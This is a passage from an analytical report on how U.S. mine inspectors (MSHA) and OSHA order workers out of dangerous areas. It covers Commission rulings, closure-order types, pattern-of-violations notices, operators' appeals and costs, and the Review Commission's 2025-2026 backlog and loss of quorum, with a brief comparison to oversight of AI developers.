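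Commissioners Young and Althen dissented sharply. The scraper had gone down the slope at about two miles an hour, between high walls, and the driver said he could have stopped it at any moment by lowering its cutting blade. Chaix eventually admitted that he had seen it stop at the bottom. The dissenters also asked why he had not sent the managers running for their radios if he thought the driver's life was at risk. Their argument about how dangerous the scraper was seems stronger than the majority's. But the majority was deciding whether Chaix's quick judgment had been reasonable, and the brakes had failed the test.

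The same hearing judge had found the brake violation itself less serious than Chaix had rated it. Jordan and colleagues saw no contradiction, because a judge decides afresh whether a violation was serious but reviews an imminent-danger order from the inspector's position when he issued it.

This result is hard to reconcile completely with the Utah case. In 1991 the Commission gave the operator credit for its other precautions, but in 2016 Knife River lost even though the driver had other ways of stopping. The time each inspector had may explain the difference. Lemon looked at the scoops seven weeks after another inspector had decided not to act, and he could study them on the surface before deciding, while Chaix was watching a loaded machine drive away. It also matters that different commissioners heard the two cases, and in 2016 one vote would have changed the result.

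### What MSHA tells its inspectors

MSHA now warns inspectors in its policy manual not to use section 107(a) for "control purposes" when there is no imminent danger. Inspectors should instead cite the violation and, where appropriate, set a deadline for correcting it. The agency describes imminence as a judgment that depends on all the circumstances, which gives inspectors considerable discretion.

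The instructions are stricter for bad air. The inspector must issue an order if a gas or other contaminant exceeds, after an allowance for measurement error, the concentration that federal health researchers list as immediately dangerous to life or health. The Commission rejected a similar automatic rule in the Wyoming Fuel case, but that rule concerned 1.5 percent methane in a return, which is an early warning of a possible explosion. Air above one of these health limits threatens anyone who breathes it.

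An inspector can also act when the gas reading is below the limit if miners are showing symptoms, because the reading is only part of the evidence. MSHA gives the example of a driller who has spent four hours in carbon monoxide at 700 parts per million. He is dizzy and confused, and his partner feels much the same. Their drill has fallen on both of them three times in the past hour, and their fresh-air tube is blocked and full of holes. The correct response is to order them out.

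MSHA requires more supervision when an inspector wants to cancel an imminent-danger order than when he wants to issue one. The district manager must approve every cancellation in writing. This makes it harder for an operator to talk an inspector into withdrawing a sound order, though it probably also makes it harder for an inspector to withdraw a mistaken one. By contrast, before using section 107(b), which covers hazards that existing technology can't fix, an inspector must talk to a supervisor and then get help from headquarters with the wording.

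Supervisors still influence what inspectors do. They assign the visits, and in the Utah case a district manager sent someone back after the first inspector had declined to act. Under MSHA's *General Inspection Procedures Handbook*, inspectors should discuss any departure from its procedures with their supervisor. An inspector can act alone when giving an oral order at a mine, but others at the agency will read the paperwork afterward.

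MSHA doesn't expect inspectors to enforce their orders physically. If someone at a mine seems about to attack an inspector, the policy is for the inspector to leave and call a supervisor. If the visit was about a complaint of imminent danger, an inspector and a supervisor go back to try again. Otherwise, nobody returns without approval from headquarters.

### How often inspectors use the power, and for what

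Imminent-danger orders are rare. From 2010 through 2016, MSHA recorded 1,821 of them at metal and nonmetal mines, which include quarries and gravel pits. That is about 260 a year, or roughly one for every 236 citations and orders of all kinds at those mines. At that rate, with today's number of mines, an average mine would get one about every 45 years.

The rate has probably fallen since then. MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* does not count imminent-danger orders separately, but it lists 1,777 "elevated enforcement actions" at all mines in fiscal 2025, out of 87,372 citations and orders. That category probably includes every imminent-danger order. If so, inspectors issued well under 1,777 of them that year, because they also issue several other kinds of withdrawal order.

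Hrica, Eiter and colleagues, at the federal institute for workplace safety research, studied the orders that metal and nonmetal mines received between 2010 and 2017. Most of the orders concerned a risk of falling. In 84% of those cases, workers were not using fall protection, were using it wrongly or had not been given any. One inspector described a delivery driver walking near the edge of a shipping container, more than ten feet up, to take off a tarp. Safety+Health's *As slip and fall fatalities continue to occur, MSHA focuses on fall protection* reports 150 fall-related orders between January 2021 and September 2022, or about 86 a year. A common reason was that truck drivers had climbed on top of their vehicles. If fall risks still accounted for more than half of the orders at metal and nonmetal mines, those mines were getting fewer than about 170 orders a year in total.

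Disasters persuaded Congress to create the power, but the typical order today probably protects one person from a fall, and the remedy may be as simple as climbing down and putting on a harness. The 2010–2016 count leaves out coal mines, which have more of the gas and dust hazards that produced the early court cases.

MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set* gives the dates on which each order since 2000 began and ended, but omits orders that the agency or a judge later vacated. Anyone who used it to measure how often inspectors are right would therefore miss many of their mistakes. The orders in the court and Commission cases lasted for very different periods:

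| Case | Hazard | How long the order lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman Coal, 1972 | Coal dust along conveyor belts | 26 hours | Upheld |
| Old Ben, 1972 (three orders) | Loose coal and dust, with possible sources of ignition | Lifted the same day or the next day | Upheld |
| Wyoming Fuel, 1990 | Methane in a return entry | Nine days, though after about six hours the inspector allowed mining whenever methane was below 1 percent | Vacated |
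| Utah Power & Light, 1990 | Poor visibility from two scoops | 57 days | Vacated |
| Knife River, 2013 | Scraper brakes that did not hold on a slope | Until repair; a mechanic fixed the brakes on site | Upheld |

How long an order lasts depends mostly on what has to be fixed. A crew can clean up coal dust in a day, but the Utah company had to modify its scoops before it could use them again. The order on the scoops lasted the longest, even though they had been running three shifts a day for five years and the Commission later found no imminent danger.

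## Closure orders for violations that fall short of imminent danger

Mine inspectors can also order people out of part of a mine when nobody is in imminent danger. These orders come under sections 103 and 104 of the Mine Act, and most require that the operator has broken a safety rule and then either failed to fix the problem or broken more rules. As with imminent danger orders, the inspector doesn't need a court's approval, and repair crews can still go in.

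Some of the orders apply only after a "significant and substantial" violation. EHS Today's *New MSHA Rule Takes Aim Nation's Most Dangerous Mines* defines this as one that contributes to a hazard reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury or illness. A missing guard on a moving roller usually qualifies, but a missing signature in a logbook usually does not. In the table, "serious" means "significant and substantial." The table is based on the text of section 104 in OpenJurist's *30 USC 814* and of section 103 in the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*.

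| Order | Trigger | Who has to leave | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104(b), failure to abate | The operator has not fully fixed a cited violation by the deadline, and the inspector sees no reason to extend it | Everyone in the affected area | An inspector determines that the operator has fixed the violation |
| 104(d), unwarrantable failure | A second violation through unwarrantable failure within 90 days of a serious one; then each similar violation | Everyone in the affected area | As above; the sequence ends when an inspection finds no similar violations |
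| 104(e), pattern of violations | A serious violation within 90 days of a pattern notice; then each further serious violation | Everyone in the affected area | As above; the pattern ends when an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violations |
| 104(g), untrained miner | A miner lacks the required safety training | That miner, from the whole mine | An inspector determines that the miner has had the training |
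| 103(j), rescue | An accident that calls for rescue and recovery work | Anyone MSHA thinks it must move to protect life | The Act sets no end point |
| 103(k), accident | Any accident, if an inspector is present | Anyone the inspector thinks is unsafe | The operator needs approval of a plan to return the area to normal |

### Missed deadlines and missing training

If a mine inspector returns after a citation's deadline and the violation hasn't been fully corrected, the inspector must either extend the deadline or close the affected area, even if the danger isn't great.

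Inspectors rarely issue failure-to-abate orders. The law firm Fennemore's *MSHA OIG Audit* summarizes figures from a 2021 audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated*. From January 2013 through September 2019, MSHA wrote up 706,007 violations with deadlines. Inspectors signed off on 218,354 of them late, including more than 50,000 that were at least a week overdue. In the same period, they issued a little over 3,500 failure-to-abate orders.

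MSHA replied, in a response published by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, that an open citation does not always mean an unfixed hazard. An operator may have made the repair on time and then waited for an inspector to check it. That is a fair objection, so nobody can tell from these figures how many orders inspectors should have issued. But until an inspector goes back, MSHA doesn't know which hazards remain and can't close anything for failure to abate.

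An order about an untrained miner removes only that miner instead of clearing an area. The inspector must declare the miner "a hazard to himself and to others" and send him out of the mine until he has had the training. The operator can't fire him because of the order and must keep paying him while he waits. This gives the miner little reason to hide his lack of training and the operator a reason to train him quickly.

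### How one violation can lead to a series of closures

Section 104(d) sets up a sequence that gets stricter after the first violation. At an imaginary coal mine it might go like this:

- **January 10.** An inspector finds rubble partly blocking an escape route. A foreman has walked past it for two weeks. The violation is serious because miners might not get out in a fire, but there is no fire and no imminent danger. The inspector decides that the foreman's conduct was an unwarrantable failure and says so in a citation. Work continues, and a 90-day period begins.
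- **March 20.** After 69 days, an inspector finds a crew in a tunnel where managers knowingly skipped a required safety check. This is another unwarrantable failure, so the inspector must close the tunnel at once. This second violation doesn't have to be serious.
- **June 5.** Managers have skipped the check again. The inspector issues another closure order, even though more than 90 days have passed since the first citation.
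- **September 15.** An inspection finds no similar violations, and the sequence ends. The next unwarrantable failure will bring only a citation, which can start a new sequence if the violation is serious.

If the inspector had found the second violation on April 20, 100 days after the first, the tunnel would have stayed open. The Act does not define a "similar" violation. The natural reading is that a similar violation must also result from unwarrantable failure, because that is the only thing the first two violations must have in common.

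Eastern Associated Coal Corporation was already in such a sequence in January 1989, when an inspector found an unguarded conveyor roller at a West Virginia mine. Miners had been cleaning up spilled coal on both sides of the roller while the belt ran. Safety committee inspections had found the same problem at least twice. At 8:21 a.m. the inspector issued both an imminent-danger order and a 104(d) order for the roller. By 8:45 the company had installed guards and instructed the miners in safe procedures, according to Ezel's *Eastern Associated Coal Corporation (FMSHRC WEVA 89-192)*.

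Eastern argued that an inspector who issues an imminent-danger order can add only an ordinary citation. The Labor Department argued that one order dealt with how negligent the operator was and the other with how grave the danger was. The Review Commission rejected Eastern's argument in 1991 and upheld both orders. If Eastern had won, an operator could have avoided the stricter sequence by letting a violation become an imminent danger.

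### Orders after an accident

After an accident, MSHA can take control of a site without finding a violation or an imminent danger. Section 103(j) lets its officials direct the rescue, but only if rescue and recovery work is necessary. The Review Commission enforced that limit in a ruling reported in Elinfonet's *Rescue and Recovery Work Necessary for Valid MSHA "j" Order, Commission Rules*.

Section 103(k) is broader. After an accident, it lets an inspector who is present issue any order he thinks appropriate for people's safety, and the operator needs an approved plan to return the affected area to normal. The definition of "accident", which dates from the 1969 coal law, includes an injury to any person as well as explosions, fires and floods. In February 2018 MSHA issued a 103(k) order to M-Class Mining after local police passed on a doctor's report that a miner had carbon monoxide poisoning.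 According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the company contested the order even after MSHA had lifted it.

These powers have caused uncertainty in emergencies. In 2017 the Department of Labor's inspector general asked Congress to clarify MSHA's authority to close mines in a crisis, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *OIG report*. The inspector general's *Despite Past Success, MSHA's Mine Emergency Response Preparedness Hampered by Persistent Issues* (2026) still listed "appropriately issuing withdrawal orders" among the weaknesses left over from earlier disasters.

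### Checking a rule instead of predicting an accident

An inspector who issues an imminent-danger order has to predict that someone could soon die or be badly hurt. The other orders require less prediction. For a failure-to-abate order, the inspector checks whether the deadline has passed and whether the repair was made. For an order about an untrained miner, the inspector checks the miner's training. An order issued after an accident responds to a harmful event that has already happened.

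Unwarrantable failure is harder to establish, because the inspector has to judge what managers knew and how badly they behaved. But both are in the past, so witnesses and records can help. The inspector still has to make some prediction, because whether a violation is serious depends partly on whether it is reasonably likely to injure someone, but he does not have to decide whether the injury will happen soon.

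Most closures are probably of these kinds, which are easier to check, because imminent-danger orders seem to be a small part of the "elevated enforcement actions" that MSHA counts each year. The count also appears to include orders under sections 104(b), (d) and (g), and perhaps some citations that start a 104(d) sequence without closing anything.

This distinction matters for AI because evaluators have little experience on which to base predictions. They could more easily check whether a developer had skipped a required safety test. But someone would first have to write the requirement, and it might be a poor guide to the real danger. An inspector enforcing rules can close an area over a fairly harmless breach but not over a grave hazard that no rule covers.

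### The pattern-of-violations power

Congress added section 104(e) in 1977 because of the Scotia mine, whose operator had repeatedly fixed violations after inspectors cited them and then let them recur. MSHA first gives the operator written notice that the mine has a pattern of serious violations. After that, inspectors can close the affected area over a serious violation even if the operator was only ordinarily careless. The mine remains subject to these closures until a complete inspection finds no serious violations.

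A senior MSHA official, not the inspector, decides which mines get a notice. Under the current procedure, described in *Secretary of Labor v. Brody Mining, LLC* (Jordan, Young and colleagues, 2014), a district manager first looks for mitigating circumstances at any mine that meets the screening criteria, and a panel then makes a recommendation. Inspectors can therefore issue these closure orders only after their superiors have issued a notice, which they almost never did for more than 30 years.

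The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) explains why. MSHA proposed a rule for identifying patterns in 1980, withdrew it in 1985 after commenters called it complex and vague, and finished another in 1990. Under the 1990 rule, MSHA would warn an operator before issuing a notice and would count only final citations, not those the operator was still contesting. Congress had not required either restriction. Organized labor opposed the second, and some commenters predicted that operators would contest every serious citation to delay a notice.

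For nearly 17 years, district offices screened mines in their own ways and issued no notices. MSHA began screening mines with a computer program in 2007, after fatal accidents at three mines in 2006. In five screenings through 2009, the program picked out 89 mines. MSHA left out ten coal mines because managers, worried about staff time, had limited how many each office could select. It dropped 11 others because, for example, they had closed or recently improved, and it warned the remaining 68. District managers later recommended notices for nine of those 68.

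Only one of the nine received a notice. Occupational Health & Safety's *Virginia Operator Receives First MSHA Pattern of Violation Notice* (2008) identifies it as Patriot Mining. MSHA never enforced the notice because the Review Commission changed some of the citations behind it. At three other mines, MSHA downgraded violations after its lawyers, expecting a challenge, reviewed them. An error also kept the Upper Big Branch mine off the last list before an explosion there killed 29 miners in 2010.

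By threatening closures, the warnings still seem to have produced at least short-term improvement at many mines that MSHA never had to close. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) reports that 94% of warned mines that stayed open cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30%, which operators cited as a reason to keep the warnings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a 30% cut was enough to avoid a notice and because mines picked for unusually bad records would probably have improved somewhat without a warning. Within about two years, 13 of the 62 warned mines had worsened enough to qualify for a second warning.

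MSHA first used the power fully in April 2011, while the old rule was still in force. It had reinspected ten mines and found higher rates of serious violations at only two, Abner Branch Rider in Kentucky and Apache in West Virginia, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Two Coal Mines Receive POV Notices* (2011). Both became subject to closure orders.

The 2013 rule removed the warning stage and let MSHA count citations that operators were still contesting. Schmidt's *Three mines on hook for pattern of violations* reports that in the first screening under the rule, MSHA reviewed 14,600 mines and sent notices to three, all in Kentucky and West Virginia. The notice to one of them, Brody Mine No. 1, listed 54 citations and orders from the previous year. None was final, so MSHA could not yet have counted them under the old rule. MSHA soon issued four closure orders there and then many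 more. Brody challenged the new rule, but the Review Commission upheld it in 2014.

Notices remained rare after that. The U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor issues Pattern of Violations notice to Morton Salt* announced one in December 2022, the first since 2014, for the Weeks Island salt mine in Louisiana. The mine passed an inspection with no serious violations in February 2025, and MSHA announced its release from the notice that April, according to the department's *US Department of Labor removes Morton Salt Inc., Weeks Island Mine* (2025).

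### Three years without a notice

In October 2026 MSHA announced that it had gone a third year without issuing a pattern of violations notice. None of the country's 12,000 mines met the screening criteria in the year to September 30, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Issues No Pattern of Violations Notices in Annual Screening* (2026).

MSHA's head, Wayne Palmer, presented this as good news and linked it to 2025's injury rate, the lowest on record (gHale, 2026, *No Mine Operators have Pattern of Violations*). His interpretation is plausible, since operators can use an online calculator to see how close they are to the criteria and improve before the annual screening. Also, because no mine met the criteria, senior officials had no recommendations to turn down this time, unlike in 2007–2009.

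But the criteria depend heavily on the number of serious violations that inspectors record, so a mine can also avoid meeting them because inspectors miss violations or rate them as less serious. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report critical of the Trump administration's mine-safety cuts, describes MSHA as understaffed. In February 2026 the inspector general was still faulting the agency for missing mandatory inspections and checking repairs late, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. MSHA, however, reports that it completed all its mandatory inspections in fiscal 2025.

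The recent cuts can't explain the whole three years, because the first of those years ended in September 2024, before the current administration took office. MSHA had issued no notices for about eight years before the one to Weeks Island. With notices this rare, three years without one is weak evidence for either explanation. The number of serious violations found per inspection hour would be more informative, especially alongside injury rates, though a fall in that number could still mean inspectors had become more lenient.

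## How mine operators contest an order and what a wrong one costs

An operator who thinks an imminent-danger order is wrong must obey it before contesting it. The challenge can go through five stages, from a meeting with MSHA to a federal court of appeals. The first hearing can come within days, but a final ruling may take more than a year, and by then the inspector has usually lifted the order.

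### The five stages of a challenge

| Stage | Time limit | What each side must show |
|---|---|---|
| Conference with MSHA | Ten days to ask for one | Nothing formal; MSHA can refuse to meet |
| Application to the Review Commission | 30 days after the operator learns of the order | Nothing yet; the application opens the case |
| Hearing before a Commission judge | "Forthwith", with no fixed number of days | The Labor Department must show that the inspector, more likely than not, had reasonable grounds to find an imminent danger |
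| Review by the commissioners | 30 days after the judge's decision to ask for it | The losing side must show a legal error, or that the judge's findings lack substantial evidence |
| Court of appeals | 30 days after the Commission's decision | The losing side must show the same about the Commission's decision |

A conference is the cheapest option. The operator takes photographs or repair records to MSHA's district office and tries to get the order changed or canceled. Requesting a conference doesn't extend the 30-day deadline for applying to the Commission, so a cautious operator also applies before the deadline.

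Federal agencies can normally skip a formal hearing when a decision rests only on an inspection or a test. Section 107(e) of the Mine Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, removes that exception, so the operator's lawyers can cross-examine the inspector. Miners' representatives can also apply to the Commission, and might ask it to reinstate an order that an inspector lifted too soon.

An operator must separately contest any citation issued with the order. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 815. Procedure for enforcement*, MSHA sends the operator a proposed fine after the inspection, and the operator then has 30 days to contest the citation or the fine. No such notice follows an imminent-danger order, which has no fine of its own. An operator who waits for the proposed fine before calling a lawyer may therefore lose the chance to challenge the order.

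The judge's decision becomes final after 40 days unless at least two members of the Review Commission (FMSHRC) vote to review it, according to the Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Commission granted all 11 petitions for review it received in fiscal 2025, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report (PAR) Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

### Which orders a judge can suspend

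Section 105(b)(2) of the Mine Act lets the Commission suspend a closure order issued under section 104, such as one for unwarrantable failure, while the case continues. To get this temporary relief, the operator must show a substantial likelihood of winning, and the suspension must not harm miners' health or safety. Under *§ 2700.46* of the Code of Federal Regulations, opponents have four days to respond, and the Commission can't grant relief before a hearing.

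Section 107(e) bars any suspension of an imminent-danger order, and the section on appeals excludes these orders from the appeals courts' general power to grant temporary relief. An operator can therefore get quick relief from some less urgent closures but not from the most urgent kind. This is sensible if inspectors are usually right, because a judge who suspended an order after a preliminary look might send a crew back under a bad roof.

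The ban seems to apply only to operators. Section 105(b)(2) also allows temporary relief from the "termination of any order", so miners' representatives could apparently ask a judge to close an area again while they argue that the inspector reopened it too early.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power to close surface coal mines without a prior hearing, because the power was for emergencies and a prompt hearing followed.

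For most operators, the quickest way to get an order lifted is to fix the problem. Freeman's miners cleaned up their coal dust in 26 hours, far sooner than any judge could have ruled. A legal challenge is faster only when the fix is slow or the operator believes there is nothing to fix.

### How long Utah Power & Light waited

The company whose two scoops an inspector ordered out of the Cottonwood mine was in that position. Its case moved quickly at first. Inspector Jerry Lemon issued the order on July 12, 1990, and the hearing took place on July 19 and 20. Each side called six witnesses, and the miners' union also took part. The parties gave closing arguments instead of written briefs, according to Ezel's *Utah Power and Light Company, Mining Division (FMSHRC WEST 90-285-R)*.

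Lemon learned about most of the scoops' 15 accidents in interviews the day after he issued the order. He amended the order on July 16 to include them, and again on July 18, the day before the hearing, to correct a diagram. The company argued that MSHA had inspected the mine about 20 times while the scoops were in use without citing them, that Lemon had waited two hours before acting, and that other mines could still use the same model. It also claimed economic hardship. The judge rejected these arguments and upheld the order 46 days after Lemon issued it, on August 27.

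MSHA lifted the order about 11 days later. The commissioners vacated it on October 31, 1991, nearly 14 months after it had ended. Even a win before the judge would not have saved the company much, since it would have regained its scoops less than two weeks sooner. Only a ruling from the bench on July 20 could have helped a great deal.

### What the operator pays

Lost production is probably the largest cost in most long closures, but it varies widely. Freeman had to stop the work of 80 men, while Knife River lost the use of one scraper. Fines can be small by comparison. MSHA proposed fining the mining company Asarco $486 for a violation linked to an imminent-danger order, according to Ezel's *Asarco Incorporated (FMSHRC WEST 2001-123-M)*. MSHA's policy in such cases was to deny operators the 30% discount it then gave for correcting violations in good faith.

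The operator must also pay idled miners under section 111 of the Mine Act. If an inspector closes part of a mine at 10 a.m. and the shift ends at 3 p.m., the miners sent out are entitled to five hours' pay. If the order is still in force when the next shift begins, that crew gets up to four hours' pay. The operator owes this money even if the Commission later vacates the order.

Miners get more if the operator's violation of a safety standard caused the closure. Once the order is final, the operator must pay them for all the time they lost, up to a week. When there was no violation, as in the Utah case, miners get nothing under section 111 beyond the first two shifts. Miners can therefore lose wages, and the operator can lose production, when a mistaken closure lasts a long time.

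Mine operators that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission must also tell their investors about an imminent-danger order within four business days, under section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. They must also give the number of such orders in their quarterly and annual reports. Even a fast hearing takes longer than four business days. Had the rule existed in 1990, a company that received an order on the same day as Utah would have had to disclose it by July 18, the day before the hearing began. The rule doesn't cover the many quarries and gravel pits owned by private firms.

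An operator gets no compensation under the Mine Act when the Commission vacates an order. Suing the government would probably fail, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over officials' discretionary judgments. A small company that wins its contest may recover its legal fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act, but only if the government's position was not substantially justified.

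Defying an order can be much worse for an operator than obeying a wrong one. An operator who knowingly disobeys commits a crime punishable on first conviction by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Managers who knowingly take part face the same penalties. The company must also pay double wages to the miners who should have left, for the hours they worked in the closed area.

Under *30 USC 818*, if the Secretary sues to enforce the order, the judge can grant a restraining order of up to seven days without first hearing from the operator. A longer injunction under the same section normally lasts until every challenge to the original order is over.

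### How often operators contest orders and win

Mine operators filed 224 notices of contest in fiscal 2025, out of 2,397 new cases of all kinds, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. These notices include challenges to ordinary citations, so probably well under 224 were about imminent-danger orders. The Commission doesn't report those separately.

It doesn't report how many orders it vacates either, and MSHA's public data set leaves out vacated orders. Operators won two of the five disputes over imminent-danger orders described earlier, but lawyers remember those cases because they raised hard questions. Even complete figures on contested cases would miss many errors, because an operator who can reopen in an afternoon by handing a driver a harness has little reason to hire a lawyer, even if the inspector was wrong. The rate of mistaken closures is therefore unknown.

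### The Review Commission in 2025 and 2026

Review was already slowing before the 2026 cuts. New cases rose 28% in fiscal 2025. The Commission's judges took an average of 222 days to finish a case that year according to its performance report, but 180 days, exactly the target, according to its later budget document. The first figure is more believable because it fits a five-year series that includes 225 days for 2024. The Commission reported that its commissioners took another 15 months on average to decide a case after accepting it, up from 12 or 13 months in each of the four previous years. The budget document gives 17 months.

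Most of these cases are about fines, and a challenge to a closure should move faster. *Trump's Latest Target* (Kelly, 2026) reports that mine operators generally value the Commission's ability to resolve closures quickly. But the same judges hear both kinds of case. The Commission's staff ceiling fell from 76 in 2023 to 55 in 2026, and the Commission expected its judges' unfinished cases to increase from 1,151 in October 2025 to 1,585 two years later.

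A government shutdown then closed the judges' office for 43 days in October and November 2025, as FMSHRC (2026) announced when it reopened. The agency's *FY 2026 Lapse in Appropriations Contingency Plan* called for keeping only four of its 55 employees at work. During a shutdown, the Commission takes only disputes that arise from a mine emergency or in which delay would seriously threaten life or property, according to FMSHRC's *Lapse in Appropriations*. An operator with an idle mine might have qualified because of the threat to its property, but it would have had to make that argument to the few staff still working. MSHA's inspectors kept working throughout and could still close mines.

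In May 2026 the White House fired Commissioner Moshe Marvit, and the Commission closed its Pittsburgh office. Kelly puts the staff losses at 16, while Bloomberg Law reported that dozens had gone, including Judge John Lewis. A lawyer with cases before Lewis said he didn't know whom to call about them. Under the April budget, the Commission was to have nine judges in 2026. A commenter on Confined Space, who said they were a former general counsel of the Commission, wrote that only three judges were left.

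Marvit sued to get his job back, and the remaining commissioners kept deciding cases until August 19, when they issued the last decisions listed on the Commission's news page. Two of their terms ended that month. FMSHRC (2026) has since posted a notice that it will resume reviewing cases once it has a quorum. The Commission also lost its quorum on August 30, 2018, when two terms expired on the same day, according to the National Law Review's *Mine Safety Commission Loses Quorum to Decide Cases* (2018). The two commissioners who remained then could still accept cases to decide later. This time only one was due to remain, and one commissioner can't accept a case.

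Judges can still hold hearings, and their decisions become final after 40 days if no one takes them up for review. The losing side would presumably have to go straight to a court of appeals. Both operators that got imminent-danger orders vacated in 1991 had lost before a judge and won before the commissioners. Today, the same orders would stand unless a court disagreed with the judge.

OSHA's separate review commission has no quorum either, so workers may wait longer for repairs that employers contest. In mining, delay mostly hurts the operator, but it can also weaken safety indirectly. When MSHA sets later fines, it counts only violations that have become final, so a backlog of contested cases lets an operator with a bad record look better than it is. The last big backlog reached more than 17,500 cases in 2010 and took about four years and extra money from Congress to reduce.

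### A late victory

Operators complain that winning comes too late to matter, and the Utah case supports them. The company had been using its scoops again for more than a year when it learned that it had never had to give them up. The usual reply is that a company can recover from lost production, but nobody can bring back a miner killed by a scoop. If a judge had suspended Lemon's order and a driver had then hit someone in his blind spot, a later ruling in MSHA's favor would not have undone the injury.

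The reply is a good argument for making orders binding immediately and for refusing to suspend them. It is a much weaker argument for slow review, because a decision in two weeks instead of 15 months would endanger no one if the area stayed closed until then. It also doesn't justify making an operator who did nothing wrong bear the whole loss. The government could compensate operators for mistaken orders without sending anyone back into the mine early. But having to pay might make MSHA hesitate to issue doubtful orders, some of which would be right.

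A late decision can still help other operators. The Utah ruling, for example, narrowed the meaning of "imminent", and later judges had to follow it. A Commission judge's ruling sets no precedent, so only the commissioners' decisions bind in this way. Until the Commission has a quorum again, an operator who wants to change the rule for other mines will have to win in a court of appeals.

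## How OSHA stops imminent danger through the courts

OSHA has to persuade a federal judge before it can force an employer to stop work. When Congress chose this arrangement in 1970, its supporters expected judges to act within minutes or hours. OSHA now gives its staff a deadline for inspecting an imminent danger, but none for getting a court order.

### From the complaint to the inspector's request

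The process often starts with a worker's complaint. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the area director, who runs the local office, evaluates the complaint and assigns an inspector. The inspector should try to reach the workplace the same day and must arrive by the next day. If no inspector can go immediately, the area director contacts the employer, asks for details and tries to get people moved away from the danger. This gives the employer advance notice of the inspection. Giving such notice can be a crime, but OSHA's rules allow it here because it may get the danger fixed sooner.

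At the site, the inspector decides whether the hazard meets the OSH Act's definition of imminent danger. Exposure to a toxic substance can qualify even if the harm appears much later, as long as the exposure is bad enough to shorten someone's life or substantially reduce their physical or mental efficiency.

An inspector who finds an imminent danger tells the employer and asks it to warn the affected workers, move them out of the area, and fix the hazard promptly, but the employer can refuse all three requests.

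If the employer agrees, OSHA doesn't go to court. The employer has to get people out immediately, deal with the hazard and give "satisfactory assurance" that it will stay fixed. For example, a contractor could pull the pipe layer out of the trench and shore the walls. A good-faith effort toward a permanent repair can be enough if workers stay out of the area until the repair is done or use protective equipment that removes the danger. The inspector has to check the employer's claims visually. OSHA then doesn't post a warning notice, but it still issues a citation and proposes a fine, and the inspector tells the workers that they had been in imminent danger.

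### From the notice to the judge

When an employer can't or won't remove the danger, the case moves up through the agency:

1. The inspector consults the area director and gets permission to post a Notice of an Alleged Imminent Danger.
2. The inspector posts the notice, points it out to the workers and tells them that they may refuse to work in the dangerous area.
3. The area director contacts the regional administrator, who oversees several local offices. They decide whether to bring in the regional solicitor, the Labor Department's chief lawyer for the region.
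4. After consulting the solicitor's office, the two OSHA officials either arrange for a court case or tell the inspector to take the notice down.
5. The department's lawyers petition a federal district court.

The notice is only a warning, and an employer can leave it posted and continue work. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1990) describes it as a statement that OSHA believes there is an imminent danger and that the Secretary of Labor will ask a court to keep workers away from the danger.

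OSHA's procedure is also slightly more cautious than section 13, which requires the inspector to warn the workers himself as soon as he finds the danger. Under the manual, he first asks the employer to notify them, and he needs the area director's permission to post a notice. He can presumably still warn people out loud while he waits.

A judge can grant a temporary restraining order before the employer has had a chance to respond. Such an order can last no more than five days, which protects the employer from a long closure based on one side's account. Because of this limit, the government's lawyers may have to prepare an emergency petition and then, within a week, a full hearing on an injunction.

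OSHA can use the same route against slower dangers. The inspector can ask the area director to act if there is clear evidence that someone will be hurt while an employer contests a citation and leaves the hazard unfixed. OSHA can post a notice when it delivers the citation or after the employer has contested it.

### Four separate judgments

In 1977 the Fifth Circuit counted the decisions that must all go the same way before a worker's complaint leads to an injunction. The case was about Jimmy Simpson, whom the Daniel Construction Company had fired for refusing a task that he thought might kill him. The court identified four independent judgments:

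- The Secretary must conclude that the complaint gives reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger.
- An inspector must visit, conclude that ordinary enforcement would be too slow, and recommend an injunction.
- The Secretary must agree with the inspector and go to court.
- A judge must find an imminent danger that calls for an immediate injunction.

The court thought Congress had wanted this many checks to keep workers from disrupting a business with indiscriminate complaints. The first check doesn't apply when an inspector finds the danger without a complaint. The third is demanding because the area director, the regional administrator and the solicitor's office all take part in it.

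Each check that can stop a mistaken complaint can also stop a correct one. Suppose each of the four decision makers wrongly rejected one real danger in ten, and their errors were unrelated. About a third of real dangers would then never lead to an injunction, while a mine inspector with the same error rate would miss one in ten. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because those who decide after the OSHA inspector rely largely on the inspector's evidence and would tend to make the same mistakes.

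### A building in West Memphis

In 2019 the Secretary of Labor went to court over a building in West Memphis, Arkansas, that belonged to Nu-Way Pool & Spa. Its support columns were broken and out of place, its walls were bulging, and it could have collapsed with employees inside. Metal sheets on the roof were also loose or missing. In *Department of Labor v. Nu-Way Products Company Inc* (2019), in the federal court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, both sides signed an agreed injunction on November 21. It required the company to keep its employees out until it had repaired the columns and the roof and a qualified professional had confirmed that the building was safe. Owners and officers who were not also employees could still go in.

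The next day Judge D.P. Marshall congratulated the parties and asked for minor changes to the wording. He wanted a progress report by January 27, 2020, and planned to lift the injunction if there were no problems.

OSHA had inspected the site repeatedly since February 2019 and opened its fifth inspection there on October 30. The company agreed to the injunction about three weeks later, though the delay was longer if an earlier inspection led to the petition. Judge Marshall had scheduled a hearing for December 17, nearly four weeks after the settlement. If the company had refused to settle, it might have kept people working between the damaged walls until then, unless the judge granted a temporary order first. A mine inspector who found the same damage in a building at a quarry could have ordered people out the same day.

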